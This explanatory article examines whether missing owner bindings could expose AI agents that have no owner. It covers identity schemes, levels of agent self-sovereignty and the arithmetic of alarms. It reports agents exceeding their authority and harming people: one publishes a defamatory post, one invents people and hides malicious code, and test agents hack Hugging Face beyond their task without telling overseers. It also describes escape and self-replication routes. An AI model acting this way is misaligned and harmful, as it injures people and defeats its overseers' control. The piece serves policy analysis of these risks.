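# Detecting AI agents that have no owner by their missing owner bindings

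## Agents, owners and the binding between them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods, writing to people or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Most agents work for somebody. An agent's owner, as the term is used here, is the person or organisation legally answerable for it, which many writers call the "principal". An agent may also keep running when no person or organisation directs it or answers for it, which makes it ownerless. One idea for finding ownerless agents is to require every agent to carry proof of its owner that others can check. An agent without that proof would then stand out, as a car without number plates does.

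### What an agent is and what it runs on

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. An agent can deal directly with the outside world, for instance with a flight-booking site, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user. An agent can also work from a loose instruction, without having its task spelled out as traditional software requires.

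Today's agents are usually built around a language model. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, gives it a goal, stores its memory and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Many people can use the same model at once, each with a separate history, memory and set of tools. Chan and colleagues call each of these running copies an agent instance and compare it to a single running program on a computer. Two instances of the same model can therefore have different owners.

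An agent also needs a computer to run on, either its owner's or a rented one, and accounts with the services it uses. Somebody has to pay for the computing and for whatever the agent buys. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) singles out computing power among these needs because money and energy help with almost any goal, but an AI cannot run at all without computing power. The owner ordinarily supplies all of these resources. An ownerless agent has to use resources somebody left behind or get them some other way.

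An AI agent may have several possible owners. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the developer who builds a system, the deployer who operates it and serves it to others, the user who gives it instructions and the compute provider who supplies the hardware. When a shopper uses a commercial assistant, these can be four different parties. In a workplace, a manager who reviews the agent's actions and the company that employs its user may also bear some responsibility. The agent cannot be its own owner because AI agents are not legal entities. Naming an owner gives the injured party and the court someone to start with, but it does not settle who must pay for a given harm, since several parties may be responsible.

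### Binding in two steps

Chan and colleagues define identity binding as a two-step process of authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent, to one instance of the agent, or to its actions. An owner binding is the resulting verifiable link. Either step can be missing. A bank may have checked a customer's passport but have no way to tell which agent on the internet works for that customer. An agent may also be firmly linked to a username without anyone having checked whether there is a person behind it.

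A Chinese system separates the two steps. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described it in July 2026, before a public launch planned for that quarter. In the first step, which happens once per person, an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security checks the person's face and then confirms to the State Information Center that the person is real. The Center is a public institution attached to China's economic planning agency. For a company, the check uses the official register of organisations instead.

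The second step happens once per agent. Each agent signs with a private cryptographic key, which never leaves the agent, and anyone can check its signatures with the matching public key. The owner registers the public key with the Center, which issues a credential certifying that the agent with this key belongs to a verified person. A credential is a digitally signed statement that others can verify. A registry is a body that records agents and their owners and can suspend or revoke an entry.

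The definition does not require the owner's name to be public. A binding can simply show that a real person is responsible, while the name is withheld from anyone without a legal right to it. The Chinese design goes further by giving no single body the whole record. The ministry knows who the person is but never sees the agent. The Center's file on the agent omits the person's name, and a reference number links it to the ministry's file. That number is different for each service the person deals with.

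Designers must also choose how much of an agent's activity to link. An agent could prove its binding once at the start of a session, at every request, or with every message. The drawback of finer linking, according to He and colleagues, is that more actions become traceable to the agent and each service can combine more of them into a history. Some actions are probably too small to link. Chan and colleagues doubt that linking mouse clicks to agents is feasible, and ask whether linking groups of actions would work better.

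### One purchase by a bound agent

Suppose a woman wants walking boots for at most €150 and leaves the search to her agent while she is at work. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, is a published specification for purchases by agents. It sets out who would sign what in this case.

1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one stating what it may buy and the other what it may pay. The woman reads them on a screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model that could misrepresent them, and approves them with her signature. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, which restricts them to that agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
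2. The agent finds boots for €129. The shop sends back a signed checkout listing the goods and the price.
3. The agent signs two "closed mandates" with its own key, one for the purchase and one for the payment. A digital fingerprint ties both to that exact checkout.
4. The company that holds her payment details compares the payment mandate with her limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop checks that the purchase mandate matches the checkout it issued and respects her limits. It then takes the money, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

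The shop ends up with good evidence that somebody authorised this agent to buy these boots, but it does not necessarily learn who. AP2 lets the shop trust the approval based on either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers, and it tells agents to disclose only the limits that the shop needs for its check. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a comparable scheme, in which the agent signs its request to the shop's website and the shop checks the signature against the agent's public key. Help Net Security reports that the shop may also learn whether the customer already has an account there. None of this amounts to an owner binding unless somebody has checked the identity of the person who authorised the agent.

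A Chinese-style binding would fill that gap. The agent would attach a fresh proof to its request, showing the shop that a verified person stands behind the agent without revealing who. The shop would keep the proof. If the purchase later turned out to be part of a fraud, the mandates and receipts would link the purchase to the agent's key. A legal authority could then compel the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, and then compel the ministry to match that number to a name. Neither agency can identify the owner alone. He and colleagues concede that this barrier is procedural rather than mathematical, so a state willing to compel both agencies can always identify the owner.

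### Identifiers, certificates and logins

A shop can easily mistake other assurances about an agent for a binding. One is an agent identifier, which shows which agent the shop is dealing with. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing web requests, so a website can confirm that it is dealing with the real ChatGPT agent. However, the signature does not show which OpenAI customer sent the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes an identifier, which establishes that an agent was involved in an activity, from its proposed registration, which also ties the agent to an identified legal person. An identifier can still include a binding, along with other information.

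Certification concerns an agent's conduct. A certificate might cover which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy it has or how it treats confidential data. An auditor could in principle certify an agent that nobody owns, and an agent with a sound binding to its owner can still behave badly. The value of a certificate also depends on the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without carrying out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

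A login determines whether a visitor may use a service. Bank logins come closest to a binding, because banks must verify who their customers are through know-your-customer checks. Elsewhere, a login often leads only to a pseudonymous account, and it works for one service at a time. No comparable system exists for dealings between two agents. When an agent uses its owner's password, the login identifies only the owner and doesn't show that an agent is acting. The OpenID Foundation, which works on login standards, argues that agents should instead prove both who they are and on whose behalf they act.

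### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues offer two terms that clarify what a binding can do. They imagine a household that lets its AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the household because one of the AIs had used a defence contractor's network. The logs point to a particular AI agent that no one claims.

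Thin identity concerns which human sent an agent. Thick identity concerns the AI itself, including whether several copies count as one agent or many, and whether an agent that caused harm still exists in any form. Identifying AIs in this second way would require sorting them into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues want this because they expect that holding humans liable will not always work. Owners may be dead, penniless or abroad, and even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. They propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, which the law could penalise directly.

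An owner binding supplies thin identity, even when thick identity is unsettled. In the Chinese system, helper agents that share their parent's connection to the identity service also share its key, so their signatures all lead to the same person but don't show which agent acted. Conversely, observers might recognise an ownerless agent for months by its memory, habits and accounts, with no human to find. The household's unclaimed agent may not be ownerless, however. Arbel and colleagues stress that people who risk liability have reason to make their agents hard to trace, so an agent with no visible owner may well have a hidden one.

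### How the proposal grew

In their 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The 2025 paper on infrastructure treated identity binding as a separate mechanism from identifiers and certificates. By July 2026 the idea had reached the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "traceable identity" second among ten principles. It calls for verifiable identifiers and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time, so that others can tell which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

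None of the jurisdictions that the companion report surveys (the European Union, the United States, China and Singapore) has since imposed a general duty to bind agents to owners. The transparency article of the EU's AI Act that Bengio and colleagues cite formally applies only to high-risk systems. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would create a federal registry, which CyberScoop's report on the draft describes as a way to establish human ownership of agents. But the registry would cover the companies that provide agents, and registration would be a condition of access to certain large platforms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the bill that month as pending before a Senate committee.

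China has gone furthest in building a system to bind agents to owners. In June 2026 it published seven documents on how agents connect and identify themselves, but these are only guidance, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), and there is no international consensus on managing agent identity. Binding through the national system is voluntary under present law. He et al. expect the pressure to bind agents to come from the services they use, and to grow as more services require proof of binding.

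## Kinds of agent that run without an owner

An agent is ownerless only if nobody directs it and nobody is responsible for it. Many agents go undirected for days but still have owners, because a court could hold someone responsible for what the agents do. For example, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes people who start an agent with OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and check a week later what it has done.

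An agent is ownerless when nobody answers for it, even if its credential still carries a name. If someone does answer for it but nobody else can find out who, the agent has an anonymous owner. An owner doesn't count as anonymous if a legal authority can identify them, as in the Chinese system, where the shop never learns the owner's name.

Whether an agent has an owner is separate from whether it obeys. After its owner dies, an agent may keep doing useful work exactly as the owner intended, while a rogue agent, which acts against the wishes of those responsible for it, may have an owner who is easy to find.

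### Abandoned, released and escaped agents

The simplest way for an agent to lose its owner is for the owner to die. Suppose a freelance translator has an agent that looks for jobs, answers clients and sends invoices. It runs on a rented server charged to her bank card each month. She dies, and nobody in her family knows that the agent exists. It keeps accepting work until the card expires. If it had an owner binding, that binding would still pass every check, and a client who looked for the owner would still find her name. Her estate might owe money for what the agent does after her death, in which case the agent becomes fully ownerless only when the estate is settled.

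An agent left running on a former employee's account usually still has an owner, because the company answers for it even if nobody there remembers it. The agent's owner binding is stale because it names someone who has left. If the company then dissolves while its cloud account is still in credit, the agent can keep running without an owner. Both examples are hypothetical, but OpenClaw users could set up agents like these today.

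Other agents may have no owner because someone intended it. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of agents that pay their own costs. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a commercial motive. An agent that doesn't depend on any single platform is less exposed to account suspensions and policy changes, so it may earn its developer more over time.

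A developer with that motive would want to keep the earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. All the copies can share one wallet with the developer, or each can have its own wallet and send the developer part of its surplus. In the third arrangement, the copies keep everything, and the developer gives up both control and income. They expect the first two arrangements to appear before the third. If they are right, many of the first agents that seem to have been set free will still be earning money for someone.

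Someone who releases an agent and keeps no control over it may still be responsible for what it does. The law typically attributes harm done by AI software to the people who developed, deployed or operated it, and Qu and colleagues propose that anyone who materially enables or benefits from a release should keep some liability. However, the agent's link to these people gets harder to prove as it changes its strategies and copies itself, because its behaviour may eventually bear little relation to the original design. A released agent could therefore cease to have an owner over some years, with no clear date on which that happened.

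An agent could also come to run without an owner by copying itself onto machines that its owner does not control. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes this full escape from two lesser events that news reports often conflate with it. These are breaking in, which means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, as criminals and computer worms have done for decades, and breaking out, which means getting out of the environment meant to contain the agent. Both have already happened, most prominently in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Full escape and the infiltration of an organisation by an AI insider were both still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October.

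In an essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball calls the OpenAI agents rogue but not sovereign and explains that they were far from escaping. Their weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. The agents did not copy the weights or look for replacement computing power, and someone could have shut them down as a last resort.

An agent may not need to steal weights, however. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to rent access to a model from services that accept cryptocurrency. An agent that escaped this way would be easier to move, because its goal, memory and tools take up far less space than its model, but the company that runs the model could still cut it off.

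### Self-sovereignty in four levels

Released and escaped agents have to keep themselves running. Qu and colleagues call an agent that can do so self-sovereign, and they define it by four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent can do its work without people overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money, computing power and services to sustain itself without a fixed human sponsor.
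- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

They treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree, with each level adding to the one before.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a human sponsor's accounts, computing power and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the agent's credentials |
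| 2. Self-funding | Hold its own money and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down the machine or account on which the agent depends |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and pass its keys, memory and policies to copies there | Others shut down copies faster than new ones start, or conditions change and the agent cannot adapt |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single organisation can stop it alone |

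These levels measure how much an agent needs from people, not whether anyone is responsible for it. The dead translator's agent is at Level 1 because it runs on accounts and money that a human supplied, but it has no owner. It will stop when the money runs out. A Level 4 agent that sends its developer a share of its earnings arguably still has an owner, though one who may be very hard to find. The first ownerless agents are more likely to be forgotten Level 1 agents than self-sovereign ones, because forgetting an agent requires no technical progress.

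A cryptocurrency wallet also gives an agent less independence than wallet sellers suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for a system that acts on what it perceives and learns, while blockchain developers use it for a program that resists tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. It lets the agent make payments without a human approving each one, but whoever runs the agent's servers can still turn them off. Such an agent would be at Level 2 at most, and only if it earned enough to cover its costs.

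Truth Terminal is the best-known agent with a fortune. Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes how Ayrey, an independent researcher and performance artist, built it by further training an open Llama model on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Ayrey gave it "limited autonomy" to post on X. In October 2024, Goatseus Maximus, a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts, made it what some consider the first AI millionaire.

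A year later, the bot was the subject of a campaign for legal rights, Walker (2025) reported in the BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*. Ayrey told Walker that the bot had claimed to be sentient, and to be a forest, a god and, at times, Ayrey. Truth Terminal is still not ownerless. Its maker is publicly known and gives interviews about it, so anyone with a complaint knows where to start. Qu and colleagues count it only as a partial form of self-sovereign agent, built to generate revenue.

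Spore.fun, a 2024 project, went further by letting agents evolve, reproduce and compete in a shared environment, according to Qu and colleagues. Reproduction is part of what separates Level 3 from Level 2. But a Level 3 agent does not depend on any one host, whereas Spore.fun's agents reproduce inside an environment that somebody provides and could presumably shut down.

Qu and colleagues find that most projects of this type depend on a single source of money, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies known as meme coins, and that a change in a platform's policy could cut it off. It is harder to tell whether a particular Spore.fun agent has an identifiable owner than it is for Truth Terminal, but Spore.fun is not evidence that agents can already survive without people.

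### The hidden owner of "MJ Rathbun"

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month, and it requires a human who understands any new code to be involved. The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published an angry post of about 1,100 words, which accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition.

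For several days, the agent MJ Rathbun looked ownerless. Shambaugh described it on The Shamblog as "of unknown ownership". He also pointed out that no company could switch such agents off, because they run on free software that is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

The AI agent that defamed an open-source developer had an owner all along. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the person running it came forward in mid-February and called the whole thing a "social experiment". The operator had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

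The operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack on Shambaugh, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and kept it running for another six days.

In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's instruction or approval at 75%. He gave 20% to the possibility that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. These estimates rest partly on what the operator said, which nobody can verify. The agent would not be ownerless in any of these cases, because someone could have stopped it at any time. It went quiet on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

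The operator came forward without giving a name. AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* lists the operator as not identified, and Shambaugh withheld clues he had found about the person's location because he did not want a witch hunt. So the agent has an owner, who remains hidden. If matplotlib had required an owner binding, the agent would rightly have failed the check, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the agent had no owner.

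### Owned agents that disobey

Agents that disobey their owners are also commonly confused with agents that have no owner. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, was testing agents' hacking skills when one of them tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. According to the institute's report, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its contribution, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

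A maintainer would have had little chance of tracing those invented people to a British government laboratory. But the agent had an owner the whole time, and that owner investigated and published what it found. A disobedient agent that covers its tracks can look as ownerless to outsiders as MJ Rathbun did.

Many people object to calling these agents "rogue". A critic quoted by Scientific American said that the agent in the Hugging Face break-in "was asked to do something, and it did it", and that it cheated to do it. OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar view of an incident at Anthropic, that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

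Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the word “rogue” lets companies avoid responsibility. In Higgins's view, the agents behaved unexpectedly, but OpenAI does not appear to have restricted them from hacking into outside servers. Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, dismisses the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

There is good evidence that the agents did not merely follow instructions. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and most carried on anyway. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but favoured continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI to the unauthorised coordination, and none did. Astral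 Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that OpenAI had turned off some guardrails and may have built the test environment badly, but argues that calling this anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point.

The sceptics and their critics are both right, since people set the goal but did not choose the method. Their dispute hardly matters for ownership, because an agent can faithfully follow a human goal without having an owner who answers for it now. The translator's agent, for example, would still be chasing invoices on her behalf. Higgins's complaint about blame makes sense only because there is a company to blame. Qu and colleagues deliberately limit their analysis to agents that pursue objectives set by their developers, such as earning money or surviving for as long as possible, and do not rewrite those objectives.

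### Has anyone found a fully ownerless agent?

Nobody had publicly confirmed a fully ownerless agent by early December 2026. Qu and colleagues wrote in April of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, and Sourbut still listed full escape as hypothetical in October. All the known cases had people behind them, or at least depended on an environment that people ran.

Qu and colleagues attributed the absence largely to the difficulty agents have in earning enough to support themselves. They cited a success rate of 2.5% for AI agents on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects. That figure dates from 2025, and the difficulty may not last. They also point out that an agent could support itself with one narrow kind of work, or earn only some of the time, and that its options widen as models become more efficient and computing gets cheaper.

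The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Abandoned agents are especially easy to miss because nobody has a reason to investigate one that still pays its bills and answers its email. Confirming a case would also mean proving that no owner exists anywhere. In the case of MJ Rathbun, no outsider could have established that the agent had an owner during the six days before its operator wrote in.

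## The argument that a missing binding exposes an ownerless agent

Outsiders can hardly prove that an agent has no owner, but an owner can easily prove that an agent is theirs. Compulsory owner bindings would use this difference by shifting the burden of proof to owners, who would have to prove ownership in advance.

This exposes ownerless agents only if four premises hold:

1. Coverage: nearly every owned agent carries a valid binding.
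2. Exclusion: an ownerless agent cannot obtain, keep or copy one.
3. Checking: the agent must deal with parties that recognise it as an agent and check its binding.
4. Consequence: a failed check leads to a response that hurts the agent, such as lost business or an investigation that ends in shutdown.

The translator's agent goes on accepting jobs after her death. Suppose that her binding lapsed soon afterward, and that a publisher's software checks every agent for a binding before sending it work. The software finds no binding for this agent and sends the job elsewhere. If all her clients do the same, the agent earns nothing.

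The argument can fail at any of its premises. If most honest translators' agents also lack bindings, the publisher cannot reasonably turn them all away. The check achieves nothing if the dead woman's binding still passes, or if the publisher mistakes the agent for a human translator and never asks for a binding. If the publisher sees that the binding is missing but sends the work anyway, the agent is no worse off.

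This four-part version is a reconstruction. Most people who propose registering agents mainly want there to be somebody to sue, and they state only some of these premises.

### Who makes the argument

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, has argued since at least 2024 that anyone who transacts with an AI agent should have to check it, just as employers and banks must check the people and companies they deal with. Hadfield (2024) pointed out in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* that workers must show identification to get a job and companies must register a name and address, but an AI agent could operate anywhere without such identification.

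Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains how this duty could make registration work as an "off-switch". The law requires anyone dealing with an agent to confirm that its registration is valid. If the agent breaks the law or fails to meet training standards, the registry can revoke its registration. Everyone who checks then stops dealing with the agent, which quickly loses its economic value. The software keeps running, but without trade the agent runs out of money.

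Hadfield's examples are agents that lost their registration. An agent that was never registered would meet the same refusals, so the off-switch ought to work on ownerless agents too, but this is an inference from Hadfield's argument.

*Law at the Speed of AI* makes this extension explicitly. It considers an agent that copies itself outside the registry. The copy has no credential, so anyone who checks for one refuses to deal with it when it seeks computing power, payment or data. As more organisations check, the copy has fewer it can deal with. The paper concedes that registration would not stop the copy from breaking into a device and using its processor. That limit matters because the paper also cites an Anthropic test in which a freely available model spread to all eight machines in a small network in four out of five trials, although the testers had made breaking in trivially easy. The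 scheme also relies on protocols from a company, Nooriam, which would presumably gain if registration became more common.

Arbel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their proposal for AI-run companies. Agents would have to present a registered company's credentials when they did business, and the other party would have to check them. An agent that secretly copied itself elsewhere would be "unbanked". A seller of computing power could choose between this agent and a registered customer, and only the registered customer would offer a contract with legal protection. They think this would leave little room for unaffiliated AIs, but they limit this claim to legitimate business.

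Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) express the fear of ownerless agents most directly. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group where Wu also works. They warn that AIs without a human principal might run on poorly monitored machines to avoid detection, and that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. Their remedy, from an August 2026 workshop, is milder than the off-switch. Each agent would carry an identifier that a registry could link to its owner, but a business could ignore identity entirely. They present this as an advantage because it reduces friction and needs no new law.

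Optional checks undermine the third premise, because an agent that already hides on poorly monitored machines could also pick trading partners that do not ask who owns it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu do want stricter requirements for risky steps such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. Those requirements, at least, would have to be compulsory to catch the agents they fear.

In an essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball also calls for an identity system that can identify agents with no human user, and warns that nobody is close to building one. But he would give such agents their own identifiers and blacklist only those that commit crimes, so lacking an owner would not in itself count against an agent.

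### Alarm, refusal and tracing

Suppose an agent without a binding tries to open an account with a cloud provider. The provider could treat the missing binding as evidence that the agent may be ownerless and ask someone to investigate. It could refuse service without judging why the binding is missing. Or, if the agent has already done damage, the provider could try to trace whoever is responsible.

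A large part of the case for bindings is that they let people trace an agent to its owner. Chan and colleagues expect people to be more willing to deal with agents bound to a legal entity, because it could be easier to obtain redress for harm. Without a binding, investigators have to rely on server logs, payment records and whatever else the agent left behind. These may eventually identify a hidden owner, such as the operator of MJ Rathbun, but an ownerless agent has no owner to identify.

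It might still be possible to trace the agent to someone who once built or released it. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, argues that this may not help, even if the maker is still alive. The maker may be in a country such as North Korea, beyond the reach of ordinary law. A shell company may own the agent on paper but be unable to pay a claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and treats the lack of an identifiable human sponsor as a reason to give such AIs their own default legal status, because rules that hold an owner or guardian responsible then apply to nobody.

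A missing binding can help against an ownerless agent only by triggering an alarm or a refusal. Both depend on coverage, but in very different ways.

### How often an alarm would be right

In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 agents, 10 are ownerless. Six of these have no binding, and the other four still have one, perhaps forged or left over from an owner who died.

At 95% coverage, about 50,000 of the 999,990 owned agents lack a binding. An investigator who followed up every agent without a binding would have to check about 50,006 agents to find the six ownerless ones. About 0.012% of the agents checked would be ownerless, or fewer than one in 8,000. At 99.99% coverage, only about 100 owned agents lack a binding, so six of the 106 agents checked would be ownerless, or about 5.7%.

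The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = u / (u + (1 − c) × n)

Here u is the number of ownerless agents without a binding, c is coverage and n is the number of owned agents.

| Coverage | Owned agents without a binding | Ownerless agents without a binding | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 50,000 | 6 | 0.012% |
| 99% | about 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
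| 99.99% | about 100 | 6 | 5.7% |
| 99.999% | about 10 | 6 | 38% |

For half of the alarms to be right, about 99.9994% of owned agents would need a binding, leaving only six without one.

The alarm performs so badly because ownerless agents are so rare in the example. At 95% coverage, 5% of owned agents lack a binding, compared with 60% of ownerless agents, so a missing binding makes an agent about twelve times as likely to be ownerless. But that raises the probability only from one in 100,000 to about 12 in 100,000.

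A larger share of alarms would be correct if ownerless agents were more common. If the million agents included 1,000 ownerless ones, 600 of them without a binding, about 1.2% of alarms would be correct at 95% coverage and about 86% at 99.99%. An alarm that is useless while ownerless agents are rare could therefore become useful if they spread, provided that coverage was already very high.

False alarms also take time to clear up. At ten minutes per agent, an investigator would need more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work, for the 50,006 alarms and less than 18 hours for the 106 alarms. Ten minutes is probably optimistic, since the operator of MJ Rathbun still has not been publicly identified despite the attention the case received.

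Some of those false alarms would be useful, because a platform might want to know about any agent whose owner is hiding, such as MJ Rathbun. But the alarm detects agents that nobody has vouched for, and very few of them would be ownerless.

Reaching 99.99% would be hard even if every owner meant to comply. Coverage includes only valid bindings, so an agent isn't covered if its credential expires before the renewal arrives or its owner makes a mistake in the registration. One such lapse per 10,000 agents is enough to produce the hundred false alarms in the example.

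New agents make it harder still. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends compulsory registration from the outset, because coverage falls whenever people deploy agents without registering them. It may already be late for that. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu cite July 2026 figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, showing that more than half of internet traffic was no longer human and that requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700%.

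### How many agents have a binding today

Nobody appears to have measured what share of agents have owner bindings, but it is probably very low. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes identity and registration infrastructure for agents as missing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, found little improvement. It judged the technical standards for agent credentials to be mature but found no widely trusted body to issue the credentials, according to the summary in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

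*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities of their own. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, so several agents present the same secret code and a service cannot tell them apart. Others let agents use a human employee's credentials.

The 21.9% figure counts organisations, not agents, so it doesn't measure coverage. An agent with its own identity inside a company's systems may also have no binding that an outsider can see. If coverage were 21.9%, about 781,000 owned agents in the example would lack a binding, and only one alarm in about 130,000 would be correct. The survey also comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and benefits if companies believe they have lost track of theirs.

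The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, has published similarly bleak numbers, some of them with vendors' money:

- Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* draws on 418 responses from January 2026. Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.
- Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time-to-Trust Phase as They Build AI Autonomy Foundations* (2026) reports that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of how their agents behave or what they can access. Strata Identity commissioned this one.
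- In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the share that could not clearly tell the two apart was 68%.

Unknown agents are the hardest case for the argument. Most of them presumably have an owner in the company, but the company cannot register an agent it does not know about, so each agent that does have an owner would set off a false alarm. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that companies make agreements with the platforms on which employees create agents, so that every agent is registered when it is created. Such agreements would not cover agents that employees build with free software on their own computers.

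Researchers disagree about whether coverage could rise without compulsion. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes offering legal protections in return for registration, and expects the resulting records to support an insurance market that keeps the system going without government mandates. Chan and colleagues expect much of the pressure to come from digital platforms, which might require bindings to stop one person from posing as many. Arbel and colleagues doubt that such incentives are enough. Some businesses prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not check, so that they can say they did not know.

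Incentives might well persuade companies whose agents sign contracts or handle money to bind those agents to an owner. They seem much less likely to persuade nearly every hobbyist, and a missing binding is not a reliable sign of an ownerless agent unless nearly every hobbyist takes part.

### Why refusal can work where alarms fail

A shop that refuses every agent without a binding makes the same mistakes as the investigator. At 95% coverage, it turns away about 50,000 owned agents along with the six ownerless ones. These mistakes matter less because the shop doesn't have to guess why a binding is missing, just as a bank can require identification to open an account without accusing people who lack it of money laundering.

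Nobody has to investigate a refusal, either. An owner who wants the agent to shop there can register it and try again, but an ownerless agent has no owner to do this.

Refusal can therefore raise coverage by itself. Suppose businesses refuse all 50,006 agents without a binding, and owners respond by registering 99% of the 50,000 that are owned. About 500 owned agents would remain without a binding, and coverage would rise from 95% to 99.95%. The six ownerless agents would then make up about 1.2% of the agents without a binding, about a hundred times their earlier share. Most alarms would still be false, but an investigator could check the remaining 506 agents in about two weeks at ten minutes each.

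The shop turns away all six ownerless agents whatever the coverage is, but coverage determines how many owned agents it also turns away. At 95% coverage, it turns away more than 8,000 owned agents for each ownerless one, and at 99.99%, about 17.

Refusing agents by default would favour owners with resources, whether or not their agents were more trustworthy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that large organisations have staff and software to manage credentials, while hobbyists, open-source projects and small organisations often do not.

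The harm also depends on what the agent was trying to do. If a shop refuses an agent buying boots, its owner may have to buy them in person. If a pharmacy refuses an agent reordering insulin, the owner could be in danger.

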